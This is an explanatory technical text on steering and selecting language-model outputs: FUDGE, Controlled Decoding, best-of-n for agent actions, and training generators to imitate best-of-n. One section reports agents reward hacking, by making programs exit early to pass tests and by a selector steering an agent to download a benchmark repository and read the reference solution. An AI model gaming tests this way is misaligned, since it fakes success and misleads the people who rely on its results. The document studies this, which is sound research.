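A discriminator that has learned from finished texts can misjudge an opening. Take "The hotel was not". Say the generator continues with "clean" 60% of the time, which gives a sentiment score of 0.05, and with "bad at all" 40% of the time, which gives 0.85. The opening is worth the average over its endings, 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. In general,

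V(opening) = E[score of the finished text | opening]

According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), this is the best possible score when the program keeps one opening and returns one completion of it. The value depends on both the opening and the generator, since another model might finish the same words differently.

A program could estimate V by finishing each opening several times and averaging the scores. With eight candidates per block and 20 completions of each, every step requires 160 completions, which can cancel the savings. Most methods therefore train a model to predict V. According to the survey, such predictions generally cannot guarantee that a discarded opening was hopeless. An opening that contains a banned word can be safely discarded, because no continuation can remove the word.

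### Gradient steering: Plug and Play

The Plug and Play method changes the generator's hidden states while it writes. A language model stores a set of numbers for the tokens so far, called keys and values, and uses them to predict the next token. If H is this store and ΔH is the change to it, Dathathri and colleagues repeat the following update 3 to 10 times per token:

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

Here g is the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH), the direction in which the discriminator's score rises fastest. The constant α sets the step size, and γ controls how much the update evens out differences in gradient size. The generator, whose weights stay fixed, then recomputes its next-token probabilities from the altered store and samples a token.

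Without restraint, this quickly produces unnatural text that gets high scores. One safeguard is to penalize the KL divergence between the altered and original next-token probabilities. Another is to sample from a mixture proportional to p̃^0.9 · p^0.1, where p̃ is the altered probability and p the original (the best exponent varies between tasks). Before rescaling, if steering raises an implausible word from 0.01% to 20%, the mixture lowers it to about 9%, while a word raised from 10% to 20% stays at about 19%.

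In the experiment described earlier, steering put far more texts on topic than ranking did, but it lowered fluency. It also needs access to the generator's internals and several extra passes through the model for every token. Each adjustment is based only on its effect on the next token, not on later text.

### Reweighting the next token: FUDGE

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a separate predictor that reads an unfinished text and estimates whether the finished one will have the attribute. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the next token t:

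P(t | text so far, a) ∝ P(t | text so far) · P(a | text so far, t)

The first factor comes from the generator and the second from the predictor. The table applies the formula to the earlier next-word example, with invented predictions for positive sentiment.

| Next word | Generator | Text will end up positive | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 40% | 0.70 | 0.280 | 46% |
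| quiet | 30% | 0.70 | 0.210 | 34% |
| noisy | 15% | 0.10 | 0.015 | 2% |
| lovely | 10% | 0.95 | 0.095 | 15% |
| haunted | 5% | 0.30 | 0.015 | 2% |

If the predictor were perfect, sampling this way would reproduce the target distribution p(x | a) exactly, without rejecting any text.

FUDGE trains its predictor on every opening of a labelled text, with each opening given the label of the whole text, so a formal sentence of 20 tokens provides 20 examples marked "formal". To save time, FUDGE scores only the generator's 200 most likely next tokens. It needs the generator's token probabilities, which some commercial interfaces do not return, but it does not need the generator's weights or gradients.

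The hardest test was poetry. GPT-2 received the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed and ended a sentence. Yang and Klein trained one predictor for each requirement and multiplied their probabilities. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time and a fine-tuned GPT-2 21%, while unsteered GPT-2 and Plug and Play never did. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time because the checker rejected loose rhymes and archaic pronunciation. In one example, FUDGE had to rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable and wrote "pretty clear", where "clear" alone would have put the rhyme too early. The difficult constraint made the writing worse, and an automatic grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

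Yang and Klein did not compare FUDGE with best-of-n. If one unsteered couplet in 1,000 were correct, best-of-n would need about 580 samples per line to match FUDGE's 44% success rate, even with a perfect checker.

On the seven topics from the Plug and Play experiment, annotators found 74% of FUDGE's texts on topic, against 45% for Plug and Play without ranking. Fluency was about the same, at 4.16 and 4.05 out of 5. Generating all 420 texts took FUDGE 15 minutes and Plug and Play a few hours. A cruder method that added a bonus to every word on the topic list often repeated those words, and its distinct-1 score was 0.16 against FUDGE's 0.34. Because FUDGE looks ahead, it could also choose words that lead to listed ones. For the space topic, it wrote about a "mysterious ship", which is not on the list but leads easily to the listed word "Earth".

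FUDGE can also change style without losing the meaning. In Spanish-to-English translation, it raised the average formality score from 0.41 to 0.48 and left BLEU at about 22. Rewriting the finished translations with a style-transfer model raised formality to 0.97, but BLEU fell to 9.6.

### Selecting blocks: Controlled Decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues bring this idea closer to best-of-n in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2024). Their system draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and repeats until the text ends. They also tested a token-by-token version, which multiplies each token's probability by e^(λV), where V is the predicted value and λ sets the strength of the steering.

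"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" trains the predictor in two ways. The first follows FUDGE and uses the final score of a sampled text as the target for every opening of that text. The second, CD-Q, trains the predicted value of each opening towards the average predicted value after one more token, weighted by the generator's probabilities. It uses the real score only for complete texts. Averaging over possible next tokens instead of relying on a single ending probably reduces noise. When the target was length, CD-Q's predictions were much less noisy than the FUDGE version's.

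In that length test, selecting from six candidates per block gave about the same average length and KL divergence as best-of-50 on whole replies. Repeated selection explains how so few candidates can be enough. For a reply of L tokens, the KL divergence is at most

(ln K − (K − 1)/K) · L/M

This limit is 2.88 nats with six candidates and three blocks, and 2.93 nats for best-of-50 on whole texts. Both methods generate K tokens for every token they keep, so the blockwise method needs roughly an eighth of the compute, excluding scoring.

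The results on human preferences were weaker. Blockwise selection clearly improved helpfulness and harmlessness over the plain generator, but token-by-token control helped little. Neither matched best-of-n at the same KL divergence. Blockwise selection also fell short of best-of-n on summaries, though it beat a model trained on preferences.

The predictor is a likely cause. On pairs of finished responses, where its task should be easiest, CD-Q identified the preferred one 63% of the time, compared with 71% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noisy training data is the reason. Results also improved with larger blocks, up to 32 tokens, the largest size they tried. If a block were as long as the whole reply, the method would be the same as best-of-n.

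Blockwise selection did match best-of-n on helpfulness and harmlessness when the same predictor, without retraining, scored text from a different generator. The gap may therefore depend on the generator as well as the predictor.

Blockwise selection also lets a chat system show the first block while it works on the next, whereas best-of-n has to finish every candidate before it can show anything. But once users have read a block, the system cannot replace it without their noticing.

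### How small errors add up

Small errors in a predictor of V affect every step of generation, whereas small errors in a discriminator affect best-of-n only once per text. Rohatgi and colleagues show how much damage this can do. In one example, a generator writes strings of the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the desired attribute is the absence of c. The predictor is correct except that it overrates strings ending in a. If it overrates them by 10%, each new letter is an a 52.4% of the time instead of the correct 50%.

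Hardly anyone would notice the extra a's in a ten-letter string. A 1,000-letter string contains 524 a's on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the correct 500. Every string still lacks c, so checking for that attribute would not reveal the problem.

In a second example, the predictor's scores lag by one token, so they don't reflect the newest token. All candidates for the next token then get the same score, and steering has no effect. A bad choice would show up only in the following score, after the program has already made it.

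Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the program backtrack. At each step it either adds a token or deletes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the generator and the predictor. They prove that backtracking prevents many kinds of error from growing with length. In experiments with nested brackets and Python test cases, the method matched the target distribution better than simpler methods.

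It is also possible to revise a text without scoring unfinished ones. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, start with a complete answer, pick a random position and have the generator rewrite everything after it. The new version replaces the old with probability

min{1, e^((r_new − r_old)/β) · (old length / new length)}

where r is the reward model's score of the whole text. With β = 1 and equal lengths, a version that scores half a point lower still has a 61% chance of acceptance. Over many steps, the results approach the same tilted distribution as soft best-of-n with a very large pool, with 1/β in place of λ.

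On grade-school mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised accuracy by 35% relative to a single answer. It beat best-of-n and did not get worse with more computation. However, the final answer came from a majority vote over the accepted versions, which may account for part of the gain. The steps also have to run one after another, and repairing an early mistake means rewriting everything after it.

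### Choosing an agent's next action

An agent's actions are natural blocks, and some are hard to undo. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) tested selection at every turn on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench v2.1. At each turn, the generator proposed four or eight actions. A second language model read the task, the history and the proposed commands, then picked the one it judged most likely to make progress. The system ran only that command. Ranking complete runs would require a separate copy of the environment for each run, which is impractical when the agent works on a user's own computer.

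The generators were K2-Horizon (375 billion parameters) and Qwen3.6 (35 billion). The selectors were Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, used without extra training. The system attempted every task four times with each combination. In the table, pass rates are averages over the two selectors, and token use includes the selector's output.

| Generator | Candidates | Passed | Turns per attempt | Tokens, relative to no selection |
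|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 70 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6–3.9 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 65 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 40–41 | 5.2–5.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2–8.7 |

With so few tasks, the gain for K2-Horizon may be partly luck. The eight-candidate result for Qwen3.6 also varied by selector. Going from four candidates to eight raised the number of successful attempts from 189 to 207 out of 356 with Kimi-K3 as the selector, but changed it only from 187 to 186 with DeepSeek.

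In one task, the agent had to split a dataset so that no directory held more than 30 items. Without selection, three of four Qwen3.6 runs put 330 files in one directory and failed. With selection, two of the eight candidates at one turn wrote the splitting script, and Kimi-K3 rejected the one that broke the limit. More generally, the selectors favoured edits and tests over further reading, and avoided repeating failed commands. On 36 hard tasks, a separate model found loops of repeated failed commands in 42% of Qwen3.6 runs without selection and about 25% of runs with it.

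Both selectors are stronger agents than the generators they guided, with reported pass rates above 80% on the same benchmark. Anyone who can run Kimi-K3 at every turn might do better to let it do the whole task. Bhandari and colleagues describe the method as more of a thought experiment than a practical approach, because of its cost.

Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) had tested weaker selectors two months earlier in *Mid-Harness*. They used TMAX-9B, a small model trained for terminal work, as the generator and ran each task in a lighter version of the benchmark three times. The model passed 50.0% of the time without selection.

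| Selector | How it judged | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B | All at once | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B | In pairs | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B, trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons | In pairs | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (an OpenAI model) | All at once | 64.6% | 68.0% |

The last row shows that the small generator was already proposing useful actions but was limited by its own ability to choose among them. Comparing pairs helped, but it took about 126,000 output tokens per run, compared with 600 for judging all eight at once. Most of the clear mistakes the trained selector still made were about what a command would do or whether it would work in the current environment.

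Selecting actions can still be cheaper than ranking complete runs. Kang and colleagues combined action selection with one restart, giving the agent a summary of its first run. This beat choosing among seven complete runs, at less than half the estimated token cost.

### Did selection encourage cheating?

A selector that rewards visible progress might favour shortcuts. Bhandari's team checked for reward hacking, here meaning passing a task's tests without solving the task, for example by editing the tests or downloading the answer. They had a language model examine all 2,300 successful attempts, with access to the task files, the full record of each run and the reference solution.

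The judge flagged 17 successes: four of the 430 without selection (0.9%) and 13 of the 1,870 with selection (0.7%). The number did not grow with the pool, falling from nine at four candidates to four at eight. In three of the 17, the agent made a program exit early to skip the code that crashed. These figures are good evidence that cheating did not produce the higher pass rates. However, the judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the selectors, so it may have missed shortcuts that this selector also failed to recognise.

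In one case the selector itself steered the agent towards the shortcut. The task was ambiguous, and the selector picked an action that tried to access the benchmark's public code repository, on the grounds that the expected answer was probably defined there. Over the next few turns it chose actions that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. Instructing the selector to choose whatever makes the most progress does not prevent this.

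### Training on the winners

All these methods add work to every request. A developer can instead pay for selection once, by drawing n texts for each training prompt, keeping the best and fine-tuning the generator on the winners. LaMDA's developers did something similar with filtered dialogue. If q is the new generator's probability, the loss is the ordinary one:

L = −E[ln q(best of n | prompt)]

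With unlimited data, the model that minimises this loss reproduces the best-of-n distribution in a single draw. With realistic amounts of data, Gui and colleagues found only a marginal improvement over the original generator. The loss uses only the best of each n texts, so the model doesn't learn from how that text differs from the rest. Results vary with the task. Chow and colleagues found that training on the best of 16 mathematics answers improved best-of-n accuracy, but less than training the generator for best-of-n directly.

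Gui's team proposed a better objective, BoNBoN, that also learns from the worst text in each pool. It relies on the formula for best-of-n, which multiplies the probability of a text of rank u by n · uⁿ⁻¹. The odds of the best text against the worst therefore grow by a factor of (u_best / u_worst)ⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor is

T_n = (n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For a pool of eight, T₈ is 18.2. Let D be the actual change in the log-odds between the original generator p and the new one q:

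D = ln[q(best) / q(worst)] − ln[p(best) / p(worst)]

The training loss is then

L = −α · ln q(best) + (1 − α) · (D − T_n)²

The second term pushes the change in odds towards the value that best-of-n would give on average. Used alone, it lets the model make both texts less likely, as long as the worst one loses more. In practice, the lost probability tended to go to very long replies. The first term prevents this by keeping the best text probable. Gui and colleagues used α = 0.005, which gave the two terms about equal influence.

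The BoNBoN experiments used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts with eight samples per prompt. BoNBoN gave higher win rates for a given change in length or KL divergence than the other training methods tested. In one dialogue comparison, a single draw from the trained model beat the original generator about 85% of the time, close to the theoretical best-of-8 win rate of 8/9, or 89%. The same reward model ranked the training samples and judged the results, so the experiments show that BoNBoN imitates selection well but don't show that people prefer its output.

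At run time, the trained model generates one text per request, where best-of-8 generates eight, and it needs no discriminator. Drawing eight samples for each of 100,000 training prompts takes 800,000 generations. Each later request saves seven, so the savings offset the initial sampling after about 114,000 requests, not counting the compute used for training.

### Repeating the process

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) also trains a generator to match best-of-n. It penalises the KL divergence in both directions. One direction mainly penalises the generator for missing texts that best-of-n would return, and the other for producing texts that best-of-n would rarely return. The method works in rounds, and each new target is built from an updated version of the model. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* points out that a single round can make the generator only as good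 as best-of-n from the original model, while further rounds can improve on that.

Each round makes selection much stronger and increases the risk of reward hacking. If every round imitated best-of-4 perfectly with the same discriminator, two rounds would be equivalent to best-of-16, and five rounds to best-of-1,024. In the earlier example where wrong answers had the wider spread of scores, accuracy peaked at about eight candidates and fell to 37% at 1,000. A developer could cause the same drop in five rounds without ever drawing more than four samples at once.

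### What training inherits from the discriminator

A model trained to imitate best-of-n also learns the discriminator's mistakes. If the reward model favours long answers or marks down a dialect, the training data will contain more long answers and less of that dialect. The trained model also inherits the loss of variety, and switching to a different discriminator now requires retraining. If the original generator never produced the attribute, the training data will contain no examples of it.

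Training also removes the protection that a small pool gives against garbled text, because the model can learn to produce texts that the original generator almost never would. For example, a model trained with BoNBoN's second term alone drifted towards very long replies. The trained model's single answer also reaches the user unchecked, unless the developer keeps a discriminator in place.

In return, the errors become easier to catch before release. The selected samples are a fixed set, so people can read some of them, and the developer can use a discriminator that would be too slow for live requests.

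Training and selection also work together. When Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise selection to a preference-trained generator, eight candidates per block did about as well as 32 with the original generator, at a similar total KL divergence.
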